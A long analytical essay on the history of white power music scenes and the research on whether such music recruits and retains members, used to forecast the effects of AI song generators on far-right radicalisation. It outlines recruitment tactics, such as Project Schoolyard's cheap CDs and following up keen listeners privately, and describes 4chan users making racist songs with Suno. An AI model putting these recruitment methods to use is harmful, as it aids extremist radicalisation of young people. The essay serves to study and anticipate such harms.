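# What the history of extremist music scenes predicts about AI-generated radicalisation content

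## White power music since the 1970s, and what AI song generators do

White power music is music of any genre whose lyrics promote white supremacy. Small labels in the American South sold racist country singles in the 1960s, but the tradition that became an international business began in Britain at the end of the 1970s, when activists around the National Front, a far-right party, tried to reach teenagers through punk rock. Over the next twenty-five years, the music gained its own labels, magazines, concerts and websites across Europe and North America. It became a standard example in research on radicalisation, the process by which a person comes to hold extremist views or to support violence for them.

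Since 2024, AI song generators have let people with no musical training make a finished song, with vocals and accompaniment, by typing a sentence. Far-right users have adopted them. Older extremist music scenes are the obvious basis for predicting what these songs will do, but the quality of the prediction depends on what sustained those scenes.

### A message in any style

The sociologists Corte and Edwards (2008), in *White Power music and the mobilization of racist social movements*, warn against identifying the music by its sound. Many observers mistakenly equated it with skinhead music, named after the British working-class youth style of cropped hair and heavy boots. Skinhead bands sounded and looked much alike, but many were non-racist or actively anti-racist, and only their lyrics and public statements distinguished them from the racist ones. Traditional skinheads liked soul, ska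 and early reggae.

White power lyrics repeat a few themes: pride in a white people supposedly under siege, hostility to immigrants, Jews, gay people and mixed marriages, and hatred of the left. Songwriters usually express these themes more vaguely than party pamphlets do, sometimes on purpose.

Defining white power music by its message means that someone has to read the lyrics and judge them, and racists did this badly. From 1979 the National Front's youth paper, *Bulldog*, printed a chart of approved songs. Its compilers picked songs for words such as "white" or "England", with little regard for what the band meant. They praised the Angelic Upstarts for a song against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The band's singer, Mensi, later complained that the right wing "would latch onto every band". Under the definition used here, the Upstarts did not make white power music, regardless of how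 many racists bought their records.

### From Leeds to an international network

The British far right had tried to recruit young people before, without success. In 1956 a speaker at the first youth meeting of Oswald Mosley's Union Movement said that British youth had nobler things in their lives than rock and roll. Worley and Copsey's *White Youth* (2016) puts the number of Mosley's active young followers at about ten. In 1964 an earlier British National Party proposed steering teenagers away from the Rolling Stones and towards the Bachelors, a tuneful Irish vocal group.

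White power concerts followed a model set by the left. According to Worley's *When punk took on the National Front*, Rock Against Racism, a concert campaign that began in 1976, drew 80,000 people to a London park on 30 April 1978. Eddy Morrison, a far-right activist in Leeds and a David Bowie fan, had already written to the music paper *Sounds* in 1977 to propose an all-white concert headlined by Bowie. In 1978 he instead started Rock Against Communism, built around two local punk bands. After police arrested Morrison following a pub fight with anti-fascists, the project passed to Joe Pearce, the young editor of *Bulldog* in London. Rock Against Communism's first London concert, on 18 August 1979, had two bands and an audience of about 150.

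Skrewdriver, the best-known band on the bill, did not appear. The punk band, from near Blackpool, had released two singles and an album in 1977. Its singer, Ian Stuart Donaldson, joined the National Front in early 1979 but blamed "record company pressure" for missing the concert. The band split up that year. Donaldson relaunched it in 1982 and released the record "White Power" in 1983 on White Noise Records, a label that the Front financed. Rock Against Communism also started again in 1983, with a secret concert in east London.

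Most of the punk scene rejected white power music. Oi!, a blunt working-class strain of punk, got a Nazi reputation in 1981 when a concert by three of its bands set off a riot in Southall, a part of London with a large Asian population. But most Oi! bands denounced racism, and one of them, the Cockney Rejects, beat far-right supporters out of its concerts. Venues stopped booking the openly racist groups, and the music press covered them only to expose them.

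Worley and Copsey call the result paradoxical, because exclusion kept the audience small but also forced the movement to build its own music scene. A scene here means the people, places, events, labels and media through which fans of a kind of music meet and come to belong. Organisers passed round directions to a meeting point and often named the venue only on the day. Summer festivals took place on a Suffolk farm owned by the father of Nick Griffin, who later led the British National Party. The politics also hardened, since the audience no longer needed persuading.

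White Noise Records put out four records in its first period and could not afford to press albums, according to *Designing Fascism* (Raposo and Bestley, 2020). Rock-O-Rama, a punk label in Cologne, solved this problem. Its owner, Herbert Egoldt, was a blues fan who had sold rockabilly bootlegs by post and cared little about politics. He released Skrewdriver's next album in 1984 and went on to issue more than sixty British neo-fascist records by 1993, on the main label and a string of sub-labels. A German government investigation led to the label's closure in 1994. Two members of the French Front's youth wing founded a rival label, Rebelles Européens, in Brest, in western France, in 1987, and put politics before profit.

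That same year Donaldson broke with the National Front, partly over money, and co-founded Blood & Honour, a magazine and concert network independent of any political party. It soon had divisions in Germany, Scandinavia, the United States and Australia.

White power music caught on late in North America. In 1987 a record seller in Long Beach, California, told the Los Angeles Times that Skrewdriver's albums sold slowly (*‘White Power’ Rock Movement in States Called Minimal*). The scene began to grow at the end of 1993, when George Burdi, singer of the band RAHOWA, founded Resistance Records in Windsor, Ontario. William Pierce, head of the National Alliance, an American neo-Nazi organisation, later bought the label. By January 2000 its website sold CDs by more than 100 bands, according to Religion News Service's *Record label uses rock to spread racist doctrine* (2000). The Southern Poverty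 Law Center's *White Power Music Festival Hammerfest 2000 Draws International Fans to Atlanta* reports that a concert near Atlanta that October drew close to 500 racist skinheads, including fans from six other countries, and that four bands flew in from Britain.

From the mid-1990s, the web let a label in a country with permissive speech laws sell to fans in countries where the same disc was illegal, and to people who would never have found the mail-order lists. Corte and Edwards cite an estimate of as many as 350 active bands in the United States and western Europe in the early 2000s. Listeners later moved from discs and downloads to streaming, which put the music on the servers of large companies that could delete it. The original British circle aged, and by 2016 Worley and Copsey described what remained of Blood & Honour there as mainly men in their fifties at occasional back-room gigs.

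### Three uses of the music

Most of the comparison with AI uses a model from Corte and Edwards. Between 2002 and 2004, Corte interviewed white power musicians and promoters, as well as people who monitored them, including Stieg Larsson of the Swedish magazine *Expo*, later famous as a novelist. The study also uses lyrics, newsletters, websites and interviews that the sociologist Les Back conducted in the 1990s.

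Corte and Edwards start from resource mobilisation theory, the idea that a movement needs money, people, contacts, culture and moral standing to act and to last. Music is a cultural resource that the white power movement can make for itself, and they identify three roles that music plays in it.

Recruitment means bringing a person into contact with an extremist group and then getting them to join, so hearing the message is only a first step. A song can reach a teenager who would never sit through a speech, and a concert puts that teenager in a room with members. At white power festivals, a leader would come on between bands and talk politics for a few minutes.

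Another is building a shared identity. The study borrows the term "framing" for how activists choose to present their cause. Early songs were openly hateful and put off many possible recruits. Later songs presented the same politics as love for a threatened people, and the listener as a soldier defending them. Because the music industry shunned the bands, promoters could also present them as honest and persecuted, and a fan who took the trouble to find the records had already done something for the cause.

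Finally, records, concerts, badges and patches brought in income that paid for parties and organisations, so they did not have to please outside donors for that money.

This evidence has weaknesses. Corte and Edwards do not state how many people they interviewed, and the interviewees were not a random sample. Much of the testimony about the music's power comes from people who sold it, including Burdi, who calculated that a fan who plays a tape five times a week hears a slogan 160 times a month. Monitors also had reasons of their own to take the threat seriously. Nobody interviewed a comparison group of teenagers who heard the songs and were unaffected, and Corte and Edwards concede that estimates of how deeply the music affects individuals are problematic. They also make small errors, such as calling "White Power" an album, while Raposo and Bestley, who went through the label's releases one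 by one, list it as an EP.

So the study is good evidence of what activists used the music for, but much weaker evidence of how well it worked. Worley and Copsey, who worked mainly from archives, fanzines and memoirs, think the far right's appeal to British youth in these years was limited. The two accounts are compatible, because a small scene can matter a great deal to the few people in it.

### What an AI song generator takes in and gives back

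Suno opened to the public on the web in December 2023. Udio, a rival built by former Google DeepMind researchers, followed in April 2024. Both produce a complete song with vocals from a text prompt, and the user needs no instrument, microphone or editing software.

In the simplest mode, the user types a line describing the song and presses a button. The example in Suno's *Android Create* instructions is "A rap song about flying dinosaurs". The service writes the lyrics and returns two versions in the requested style. This takes seconds, according to Suno's *Make a song in Simple Mode*. A user who dislikes both can change the description and try again.

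The other mode gives users more control. They paste in lyrics or ask for some, describe a style and add a title. Suno also lets them turn off the vocals and adjust how strange the result should be. Users keep the rights to lyrics they write themselves, according to Suno's *Can I use my own lyrics?* This mode matters most for political songs because someone with a message but no tune can write the words and have the model generate the rest.

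Other companies offer similar services. Google's Lyria 3 makes a track with instruments and vocals from a short request, and Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Lyria* invites users to upload a picture as the prompt instead. The models available to users also change. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, reports that Suno released new models in September 2026, developed with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe, and will retire all its earlier ones under a settlement with Warner.

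In 1983, Skrewdriver needed musicians who shared or at least tolerated its politics, a studio, a pressing plant and a label that could fund the work, and the label ran out of money. An AI song generator removes the need for nearly all of the money, skill and time that go into producing a song, as distinct from getting it heard. It also lets users choose a genre by typing its name. White power labels took two decades to spread from punk into metal, folk and ballads. In the 1990s, Patrick Harrington, a former National Front figure, told Back that there was "a lot of potential" in electronic music and rap, which the Front had left alone and which someone could now try in an afternoon.

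### When the past is a guide

White power music has recruited people, and AI makes more of it, but this predicts more recruits only if the conditions under which the music recruited people still hold. Each of the three roles Corte and Edwards describe depended on such conditions.

White power music helped the movement recruit because fans could hardly get the songs without coming into contact with it. In 1985, a British teenager who liked a Skrewdriver tape and wanted more had to go through a paper seller outside a football ground, a mail-order list or a stranger at a meeting point. An AI song can turn up in a social media feed without putting the listener in touch with anyone. If it recruits, something else has to supply the contact, perhaps a chat group or a link under the video, and whether that happens is an empirical question. The older music also raised money because fans had to buy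 discs from the movement to hear it at all, and it built a shared identity around real bands that fans could follow, meet and believe in.

Not all of the changed conditions suggest a weaker effect. The old scene stayed small partly because shops, venues and distributors shut it out, and partly because its record sleeves made its politics obvious. A generated pop song with a friendly voice and a made-up artist's name avoids both problems at first. Such songs may reach many more people than Blood & Honour did while drawing far fewer of them into a movement. If so, a forecast that copied the 1980s would underestimate reach and overestimate recruitment. Each condition has to be checked separately against what has happened since 2024.

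## Whether extremist music recruits young people, and how

The claim that music recruits young people can mean four things. A teenager may hear a white power song, like it enough to keep playing it, meet members of a racist group through it, and join the group. Usually fewer people reach each step than the one before, and the evidence differs for each. Psychologists can test a song's effects on listeners over a few minutes, but researchers studying why people joined have mostly had to rely on the accounts of those who did.

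Experts who disagree about music are sometimes describing different stages of radicalisation. Three American academics seem to disagree in The Defense Post's 2019 news article *Sounding out recruits*. Jessie Daniels, a sociologist, thinks the far right uses music to spread its message and make it more acceptable, but not to recruit directly. Mark Hamm, a criminologist, calls music the primary driver of radicalisation among British and American neo-Nazi skinheads in the 1980s and 1990s, but thinks it has since lost much of that power. Pete Simi, a sociologist with long fieldwork experience among American extremists, considers music still important but only one tool among several. Daniels is mainly describing what happens when people hear songs, while Hamm is describing a subculture that people joined, so both could be right.

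### Emotion first, ideology later

George Burdi of the white-power label Resistance Records said racist groups had struggled for years because they appealed to reason and neglected emotion. William Pierce, who later owned the label, thought young people cared less about ideology than about what he called "resistance music". In their view, a song first makes the listener feel pride or grievance, and somebody explains the politics afterwards.

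Vague lyrics help extremist music recruit young people. Corte and Edwards contrast the ambiguous songs at white power festivals with the speeches between bands, in which leaders stated their programme outright. A teenager could take a song about loyalty or betrayal to be about his own life, and the speaker would then tell him who the enemy was.

Burdi's other argument was about repetition. The figure of 160 hearings a month came from a song that contained the slogan eight times, and it assumes a fan who already plays the song five times a week. Someone who hears the song once, by accident, hears the slogan only eight times. The argument therefore applies to people who already like the music and doesn't explain how they came to like it. Burdi also doesn't estimate how much effect each hearing has. The hundredth hearing may add nothing that the tenth didn't, and a listener may stop noticing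 the words.

AI song generators change this calculation because they make it easy to produce many songs, whereas Burdi's 160 came from one song that somebody loved. A listener who gets a different generated song every day may never play any of them twice. But a user could put the same slogan into a hundred songs in a dozen genres, and a listener who heard several of them would get some repetition without having a favourite.

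Burdi and Pierce, who sold the records, also needed the theory that music recruits young people in order to win support inside the movement. Many older racists disliked rock music, and Pierce had to persuade them that a record label was worth the movement's time. Resistance Records urged supporters to buy at least ten copies of its magazine a month and hand them out in their neighbourhood, saying this might save a young person's life.

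### Project Schoolyard

In 2004 Panzerfaust Records, an American white power label, tried to recruit young people through music with a campaign called Project Schoolyard USA. According to Corte and Edwards, the label compiled a sample CD of its most accessible songs in a mix of styles, choosing those with the least openly political lyrics. It priced the disc at 15 cents so that activists could buy large quantities, and volunteers gave the discs to middle and high school students.

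The next step depended on the volunteers. A teenager who accepts a free CD is under a small obligation to the volunteer, and the two have something to talk about when they next meet. If the teenager liked the songs, the volunteer could suggest a party or a meeting of local sympathisers, and might later invite them to a concert.

The disc probably also helped activists choose whom to invite. They lost only 15 cents on a student who threw it away, and they could spend their limited evenings on those who came back for more. Music could therefore help a group recruit even if it changed nobody's mind, because the group could see who was already receptive.

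Corte and Edwards, relying here on a report by the Southern Poverty Law Center, do not say how many discs volunteers handed out or how many teenagers joined. The project is good evidence of what recruiters believed and how they planned to work, but not that the plan succeeded.

At 15 cents a disc, or $150 for a thousand, it was already very cheap by 2004 to give a teenager a white power song. It was harder to obtain the time of people willing to stand near a school, remember faces and host parties. An AI song generator makes the songs cheaper to produce, but it does not supply those people.

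### Seven minutes in a waiting room

One experiment has tested what white power music does to people who did not choose to hear it. In *Does the Music Matter?*, LaMarre, Knobloch-Westerwick and Hoplamazian (2012) randomly assigned white American college students to hear one of three kinds of music, then measured how they divided money between ethnic groups. Ohio State University's own account, *Rock, Pop, White Power* (2012), describes the set-up in detail.

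The researchers told 148 undergraduates that the study was about using tuition money to fund student groups. Each student first sat for seven minutes in a waiting room, without a phone or anything to read, while music played softly. Some heard Top 40 pop, including Justin Timberlake and Gwen Stefani. Others heard mainstream rock, such as Bruce Springsteen and the White Stripes. The rest heard white power rock by Skrewdriver, Bound for Glory and Prussian Blue, a duo of young sisters with a fairly mellow sound.

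Each student then said how the money should be split between four groups. The descriptions were identical except for the group each one served: African American, Latino American, Arab American, or rural and agricultural studies. The last stood in for white students, because people in an earlier test had strongly associated it with whites. The average shares were roughly as follows.

| Music in the waiting room | Rural and agricultural (white) | Latino American | African American | Arab American |
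|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 pop | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Mainstream rock | 35% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| White power rock | 40% | 25% | 16% | 15% |

White power rock raised the white group's share by 15 percentage points compared with pop. Ordinary rock, which had no racial lyrics, raised it by ten, leaving about five points attributable to the racist songs. Those songs also cut the African American and Arab American groups' shares by six or seven points. Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick, one of the researchers, called those cuts "almost punitive". The Latino group lost nothing, which is hard to explain if the songs had stirred up hostility to non-white people in general. With about fifty students for each kind of music, some of this pattern may be chance.

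The comparison between pop and rock also had no group that waited in silence, and the pop playlist was ethnically mixed, so it is unclear whether rock made students favour whites or pop made them more even-handed than usual.

Still, because the researchers decided who heard what, existing taste cannot explain the differences. This is the best available evidence that hearing the music affects listeners. But the students made only one decision, minutes after the music stopped, and the researchers took no measurements beforehand or weeks later. The students also did not meet any activists. Knobloch-Westerwick warned against concluding that the students were racists, and thinks that music activates biases that nearly everyone already has.

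Research on other kinds of music gives a sense of how large such effects tend to be. *A Meta-Analysis of Studies Examining the Effect of Music on Beliefs* (Carbone and Vandenbosch, 2023) combined 82 studies with about 22,000 participants. It found an average correlation of 0.17 between exposure to music and beliefs that matched the music's message, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of that size accounts for about 3% of the differences in people's beliefs. The correlation was 0.19 for beliefs about race and ethnicity. For political beliefs it was 0.12, but that estimate came from only seven measurements and could not be distinguished from zero.

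The correlation fell with age, from 0.34 for adolescents to 0.23 for young adults and 0.07 for people over 25. White power labels targeted teenagers, so an average across all ages would understate how much their songs could affect the intended audience.

Carbone and Vandenbosch advise against reading their results as proof of causation. About half of the effects came from samples too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.17. Most of the studies were experiments in which a researcher picked the song, so they provide much better evidence about the minutes after listening than about years of listening, and little evidence about who would have chosen the song.

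### What former members remember

The largest body of interviews on this question comes from *Recruitment and Radicalization among US Far-Right Terrorists* (Simi, Windisch and Sporer, 2016), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. Its section on recruitment uses life-history interviews with 34 former members of violent white supremacist groups, 30 men and four women. The interviews typically lasted three to six hours and began with the person's earliest memories.

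Simi and colleagues conclude that music was the most common and most effective recruitment tool, which is a stronger claim than their data support. In their sample, 88% (about 30 people) talked about being attracted to white power music, but only ten described it as a main tool of recruitment, and some of those ten had used music to recruit others. Fifteen described leaflets or face-to-face approaches. The claim that music was the most effective tool rests on the opinions of former members, several of whom said, in effect, that nothing worked better.

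The accounts are more useful for showing the order in which things happened. Andrew, a man in the study, was drinking outside a concert when a friend gave him her headphones, which were playing Skrewdriver. When he asked who it was, she named the band and told him about a skinhead group in St. Louis whose members were "all cool people". Within about a minute, someone he already knew had played him a song he liked and given him an invitation. Adam met members first, and they introduced him to the bands. Ricky, who said he was not racist at the time, joined a brawl at a concert on the side of skinhead friends from high school. Another former member, Abby, remembered giving out CDs at middle and high schools, much as Panzerfaust had planned.

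Simi and colleagues also sorted the 34 people by how they entered the movement. Members recruited 27 of them. Ten of these had no contact with organised extremism before they were recruited, although some had grown up with racist relatives. The other 17 had already come across extremist ideas through music, films, family or friends, but started to radicalise only after members brought them in. The remaining seven radicalised on their own, by seeking out material, before they approached any group.

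In a separate analysis of 20 interviews, the researchers looked at the moment when each person came to identify as a member. Sixteen people mentioned entertainment, a category that includes concerts but covers more than music, and 15 mentioned friends. Fourteen mentioned both, so only two described entertainment without friends. Concerts gave newcomers a sense of belonging and a place to meet members.

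Another recollection gives a rough idea of how well recruitment works when it relies mostly on propaganda. Donald, a former member of White Aryan Resistance, compared leafleting to "fishing in an almost empty pond". He reckoned that a thousand pieces of literature might bring in one new member. Even then, he would meet the people who responded, sound them out and drop the unsuitable ones.

Simi and colleagues found their interviewees through Simi's existing contacts, former members who had gone public, and referrals from both. Those who said when they joined had done so about 21 years earlier on average, at age 17 or 18. The typical interviewee therefore joined in the early 1990s, before file-sharing and social media, when fans copied tapes for one another. Retelling may have reshaped memories that old, and former members may find it easier to blame a band than their own decision to join.

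### Whether the already racist seek out the music

The main rival explanation is that the music attracts people who are already racist. If so, members' racism would explain both why they joined and why they like white power music, and the songs would have had little effect.

The 88% figure is the share of members who liked the music, so it cannot show whether the music recruited them. For that, we would need to compare how often listeners joined with how often similar teenagers who had never heard the songs did. Simi and colleagues interviewed only people who had joined, and some of them, like Adam, came into contact with the group first and discovered the bands through it.

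Many recruits were probably already inclined towards extremism. Simi and colleagues report that 28 of the former members, about 90% by their calculation, had encountered racist or antisemitic beliefs in childhood. Another chapter of the same study also gives 28, but out of a larger sample of 44, which is less than two thirds. Either figure needs to be compared with the rate among other white Americans of the same generation, many of whom also heard racist talk at home but never joined an extremist group.

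Sebastian, a former member of Hammerskin Nation, doubted that he would ever have become fully involved without the music. He also said that years of fights and thefts in his neighbourhood, which he blamed on black residents, had made him ready for what the recruiters told him, and that otherwise he might have shrugged off their leaflets. Both may be true, since a recruit may need both the grievance and the music. LaMarre also acknowledged to The Lantern, Ohio State's student newspaper, that people tend to pick music they relate to.

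Research on social media has the same difficulty. In *Radicalized by TikTok and Co.?*, Quent and Stein (2026) analysed a spring 2024 survey of 2,099 people in Germany aged 16 to 27. The survey included no questions about music, but it covered the platforms on which AI songs now circulate. Respondents rated six far-right statements from 1 to 5, and the average score was 2.67. Daily TikTok users averaged 2.83, and people who never used it averaged 2.27. For Telegram, a messaging service with large and lightly moderated channels, the averages were 3.28 and 2.39.

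Quent and Stein then allowed for gender, education, region and size of community. Each step up a four-point scale of TikTok use still went with a rise of 0.12 in the far-right score, so daily users would score about 0.37 higher than non-users with the same background. Facebook and Telegram use had similar links to the score, Instagram use had none, and frequent Reddit users scored lower. On a common scale, the links for TikTok (0.143), Telegram (0.143) and Facebook (0.147) are practically identical, although Quent and Stein describe TikTok's as clearly weaker. They linked sympathy for Alternative for Germany, the country's main far-right party, to use of Telegram and Facebook but not TikTok.

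Self-selection could explain all of these differences, even though they remain after adjusting for gender and education. Those adjustments do not account for a teenager's existing opinions, and a racist 18-year-old may choose Telegram because other racists are there. Quent and Stein argue that the differences cannot come purely from self-selection, but they later concede that a survey taken at a single time cannot show whether the opinions or the platform use came first. They cite stronger evidence from Schaub and Morisi, who found in 2020 that the spread of broadband in Italy and Germany had increased votes for populist parties. This evidence is stronger because a household's politics presumably had little effect on when fast internet reached its street. However, it concerns voting, which is much less extreme than joining a violent group.

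Selection and influence can also reinforce each other. Quent and Stein describe an experiment with automated TikTok accounts in which those that showed only a slight interest in politics received more and more political videos, especially from Alternative for Germany. A mild inclination can thus lead to heavy exposure, which may strengthen the inclination. Nobody has yet followed a group of teenagers for several years to see what they believe beforehand, how much white power music they hear and whom they meet, which would be necessary to separate selection from influence properly.

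Self-selection probably explains most of the difference between a teenager who plays a white power song once and one who plays it 160 times a month. It does not explain LaMarre's results, and it matters less for recruitment than it may seem, because a sixteen-year-old can hold racist opinions without knowing anyone in a racist group. The songs gave such teenagers a reason to talk to members and an enjoyable way to spend time with them, which seems to have been the music's main contribution to recruitment. The music probably converted people without racist leanings much less often.

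### More songs and no recruiter

If that is right, a large increase in AI songs should mostly mean that many more people hear the message, including people who would never have gone to a white power concert. The typical effect on each of them should be small, though larger for teenagers than for adults. Quent and Stein point out about TikTok that small effects on a very large audience can still matter for public opinion.

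Listeners should also like the songs somewhat more, because users can generate them in whatever style a listener prefers. The people most likely to return to the songs already lean towards the message. For them, a steady supply of songs may do what Burdi hoped one tape would do, although it is unclear whether a generated song can become a favourite.

Membership should grow much more slowly than plays. Leaflets often carried contact details, and Donald met the people who got in touch, whereas most plays of a song in a feed end when the listener scrolls on. Donald's rate of one recruit per thousand leaflets is therefore too high to apply to plays. For a song with a million plays, it would give a thousand recruits, twice the crowd at the Hammerfest concert near Atlanta in 2000.

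This forecast could be too low for two reasons. First, seven of Simi's 34 interviewees radicalised without a recruiter, at a time when extremist material was hard to find. That share may well be higher for people growing up now, and someone who radicalises alone can become violent without joining a group. Second, activists could start using AI songs the way Panzerfaust used its sample CDs. An activist who posts a song, reads the comments and privately messages the keenest listeners can approach far more teenagers in an evening from home than a volunteer could in a schoolyard. The number of people doing this is likely to affect recruitment more than the number of songs.

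## Scene membership, and what is lost when songs need no band

Recruiters used white power concerts to find newcomers, but much of the crowd already believed in the cause. Those people came to see friends, shout along to songs they knew and spend an evening among people who agreed with them, so concerts also helped to keep members in the movement. AI song generators may change how well music keeps members more than how well it attracts new ones, because a person can now have the songs without spending an evening with other members.

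### What makes a scene

A music scene differs from an audience because its fans meet and come to feel that they belong to it. An audience is everyone who hears a song, even if they never learn that anyone else has heard it, so Skrewdriver's audience included the students who heard the band's music in an Ohio waiting room. A fan group is people who like a particular performer and know that others do too. It depends on that performer, whereas the white power scene continued after Ian Stuart Donaldson died in a car crash in 1993.

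An organisation has leaders and some way of deciding who belongs. A clear example is Hammerskin Nation, a skinhead group that began in Dallas. Its members wore a tattoo, and the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Hammerskin Nation Emerges from Small Dallas Group* reports that three of them once cut it off the body of a skinhead who had betrayed the group. The Hammerskins also sponsored at least seven concerts within a few months in 1999, in six American states and in Budapest. Someone could go to such concerts for years without becoming a Hammerskin.

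Membership of a scene is informal. People belong when they think of themselves as part of it and others recognise them, and they can be more or less involved. One person might own two CDs and see a band once a year, while another runs a label.

### Living rooms, festivals and websites

Before Pete Simi interviewed former members about recruitment, he and two other sociologists studied the American white power scene up close (Futrell, Simi and Gottschalk, 2006). They spent time with racist activists in Idaho, the Southwest and southern California. They watched activists make live internet broadcasts, went to parties, bar concerts and festivals, and made 21 visits to activists' homes, each lasting between a day and three weeks. They also interviewed 59 activists, 43 men and 16 women, and examined 48 of the movement's websites.

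The study treats the scene as every movement event organised around music, and argues that participants experienced these events as connected. A house party led to a concert, which people then talked about online. The study distinguishes three dimensions.

The local scene consists of gatherings that people in one area can easily get to. In December 1999, more than 100 skinheads came to a club in Anaheim, California, to hear Youngland, a band from the same county, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Behind All the Noise of Hate Music*. The club's owner had booked the show without knowing what it was. In Social Science Space's *Hate Rock 101* (2012), a sociologist who had studied skinheads undercover recalls that most venues refused such bands, so other shows took place in basements or at "white family picnics" on private land.

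The translocal scene links local scenes. Bands tour, fans travel to festivals and labels sell the same records everywhere, so strangers from different countries can meet and find they know the same songs. The virtual scene exists online, which in the early 2000s meant websites, discussion forums and internet radio.

Activists told the researchers that all this gave them pride, dignity, pleasure, love and a sense of kinship. Futrell, Simi and Gottschalk argue that these feelings kept people committed to the movement. At some concerts the crowd repeated a single chant for five or ten minutes, saluting in unison. Each person could see and hear everyone else taking part, and knew that they could see him. Acceptance mattered too. Marco Balestrino, the singer of a non-racist Italian skinhead band, told Corte that Donaldson and the National Front had won people over by "showing acceptance toward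 the skinheads where no one else did".

The study is much better evidence about people who stayed than about people who might have joined. Only seven of the 59 interviewees were 25 or younger, and nearly half were between 26 and 35. The researchers acknowledge that the scene repelled or frightened many who came across it, and that they focused on its committed members, so someone who went to one concert and never came back was unlikely to be interviewed. The kinship could also be brutal. George Burdi, who left the movement after going to prison for assault, told the Southern Poverty Law Center that friends at concerts beat each other up and laughed about it afterwards with their eyes swollen shut.

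### Hammerfest 2000

Hammerfest, a festival held in October 2000 in the small town of Bremen, Georgia, brought together the local, translocal and virtual sides of the scene. The crowd of nearly 500 included Americans and fans from Austria, Canada, France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain. Brutal Attack, Hate Crime and Extreme Hatred headlined. The labels Panzerfaust and Resistance sponsored the weekend after months of arranging it with contacts abroad.

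Georgia's newspapers did not cover the festival, and the local authorities did not turn up. People in Bremen may never have known about it, but skinheads on another continent did. The Southern Poverty Law Center attributed this reach largely to the internet and cheap flights. By then fans could buy music by 123 American and 229 foreign white power bands online, and internet radio stations played it at all hours. A fan in Spain could therefore have already known the bands before seeing them, and the festival was a chance to meet other people who knew them too.

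At a Cleveland concert that Religion News Service described in 2000, about 200 people had followed a map to an address where they collected directions to a rented hall. Two tables stood next to the beer kegs, one with CDs from Resistance Records and the other with literature from the National Alliance, which owned the label. Fans who came for the music could pick up the Alliance's literature as well. Erich Gliebe, who managed the label, also led the Alliance's Cleveland chapter.

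In February 2003 the National Alliance ran a folk festival in Sacramento under the name "Inter Cultural Group". The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Neo-Nazi Groups Use Traditional Folk Music Festivals to Recruit Radicals* reports that visitors paid $35 in advance and waited outside while Celtic music played. Inside, tables of neo-Nazi merchandise lined the hall, and speeches followed. Hammerfest probably had stalls and speeches as well, since both of its sponsors made their living selling CDs and leaders commonly spoke between bands at white power festivals.

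Travelling to such an event also took effort, so someone who had flown from Spain to Georgia, or even followed a map around Cleveland, had shown the others that he was serious. He probably went home with names and addresses.

### The 4chan threads

Music threads on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum, had some of the same features without the travel. *Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) analysed threads on the forum's "politically incorrect" board where users made racist and antisemitic songs with AI song generators. Users had written thousands of posts of this kind since the release of Suno, one of these generators. They made songs in languages including English, German, Portuguese, Arabic and Dutch, and often set the same lyrics in different genres to suit different listeners.

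The threads worked much like an amateur songwriting class. Users posted links to their songs, often with the prompt and the name of the service, and asked for comments. When a newcomer complained about the melody and rhythm of his song, another user suggested getting a chatbot to help with the rhymes and asking for a bluegrass banjo so that it would sound less like pop-country. Some took pride in what the forum had achieved. One thanked 4chan for helping to test the tools and was pleased to see the results all over the internet.

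Other users described listening alone. One, who claimed to have made two full albums and published 40 songs, wrote, "I only make my own music anymore." Another listened only to songs he had made with Suno on themes such as honour and duty. Lopes reports that many users said something similar, and argues that they could now isolate themselves inside an extremist ideology to a degree that music alone had rarely allowed.

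This evidence is thin. Lopes quotes two users, does not count the rest, and has only those two users' word for what they play at home. Anonymous posters also have reason to boast about how good their songs are. People in the older scene could isolate themselves too. Several of Corte's interviewees said that children played white power records and watched a neo-Nazi video magazine instead of watching MTV.

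But those children were listening to the same records as other people in the scene. American garage bands covered Skrewdriver in the 1980s, and a German band due to play in England in 2025 still covered its songs regularly, so a teenager who knew the songs could join in almost anywhere. If every listener makes his own songs, he can't join in this way, because nobody else knows them.

The threads therefore have some parts of a scene. Users share an interest and a place to meet online, and experienced users pass on skills to newcomers. *Cyberculture and the Endurance of White Power Activism*, an earlier study of the movement's websites, concluded that online contact gave members companionship and a sense of belonging. The 4chan users may well have felt something similar. But the study also tied those websites closely to offline activism, and Lopes describes no concerts, parties or friendships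 that grew out of the 4chan threads.

The forum's design makes such ties hard to form, because posts normally carry no username and old threads disappear as new ones replace them. If someone helps ten beginners, none of them may recognise him the following week, so he has little standing to gain and nobody has much reason to invite him anywhere.

The older scene depended on people getting to know one another, partly because a band needs several members to turn up. Wade Michael Page, who murdered six people at a Sikh temple in Wisconsin in 2012, had filled in on guitar or bass for several white power bands and toured Europe with one of them. That band's singer told the sociologist behind *Hate Rock 101* that they had played more than 200 shows together. During undercover research, the sociologist also replaced a skinhead band's singer who was too drunk to stand, and got through the set by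 steering the band towards covers of non-racist punk songs. The music was so simple that people could move from the crowd to the stage at short notice, and bands often needed them to, whereas a song generated with Suno needs no one to fill in.

So the threads contained a small scene of makers and a number of solitary listeners, and the same person could be both. He might swap songs and advice for an hour, then listen to his own work for the rest of the week. This membership was weaker than what the older scene offered, but much easier to get.

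### The same song in a hall and in a bedroom

Suppose an AI song generator produces a rousing song with a racist chorus. Two hundred people hear it in a rented hall like the one in Cleveland, and the seventeen-year-old who typed the prompt hears it at home through headphones. The recording is the same, so any difference in its effects must come from the setting.

The short-term effects on attitudes should still occur when someone generates a song and listens to it alone in his bedroom, since the students LaMarre and colleagues tested had no band or crowd around them either. Repetition works at home too, if he plays the song again. He may even enjoy it more than a stranger's song because he helped make it.

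A boy who generates a song at home does not learn that other people agree with him. At a concert, each person hears 200 others sing the chorus and can see that nobody objects. An opinion they had kept to themselves now looks normal, at least in that room. The boy knows only that software will produce the song he asks for. If he posts it, approving comments may reassure him, but he cannot tell how many people wrote them or whether any of those people would stand next to him in public.

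Other people can also make his views look more widely shared than they are. Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) reports that an AI-made video of a march with Union Jacks and St George's Cross flags was shared thousands of times in November 2026. Someone who watches such a video at home may overestimate how many people agree with him. It can encourage him in some of the ways a crowd would, but he does not meet anybody by watching it.

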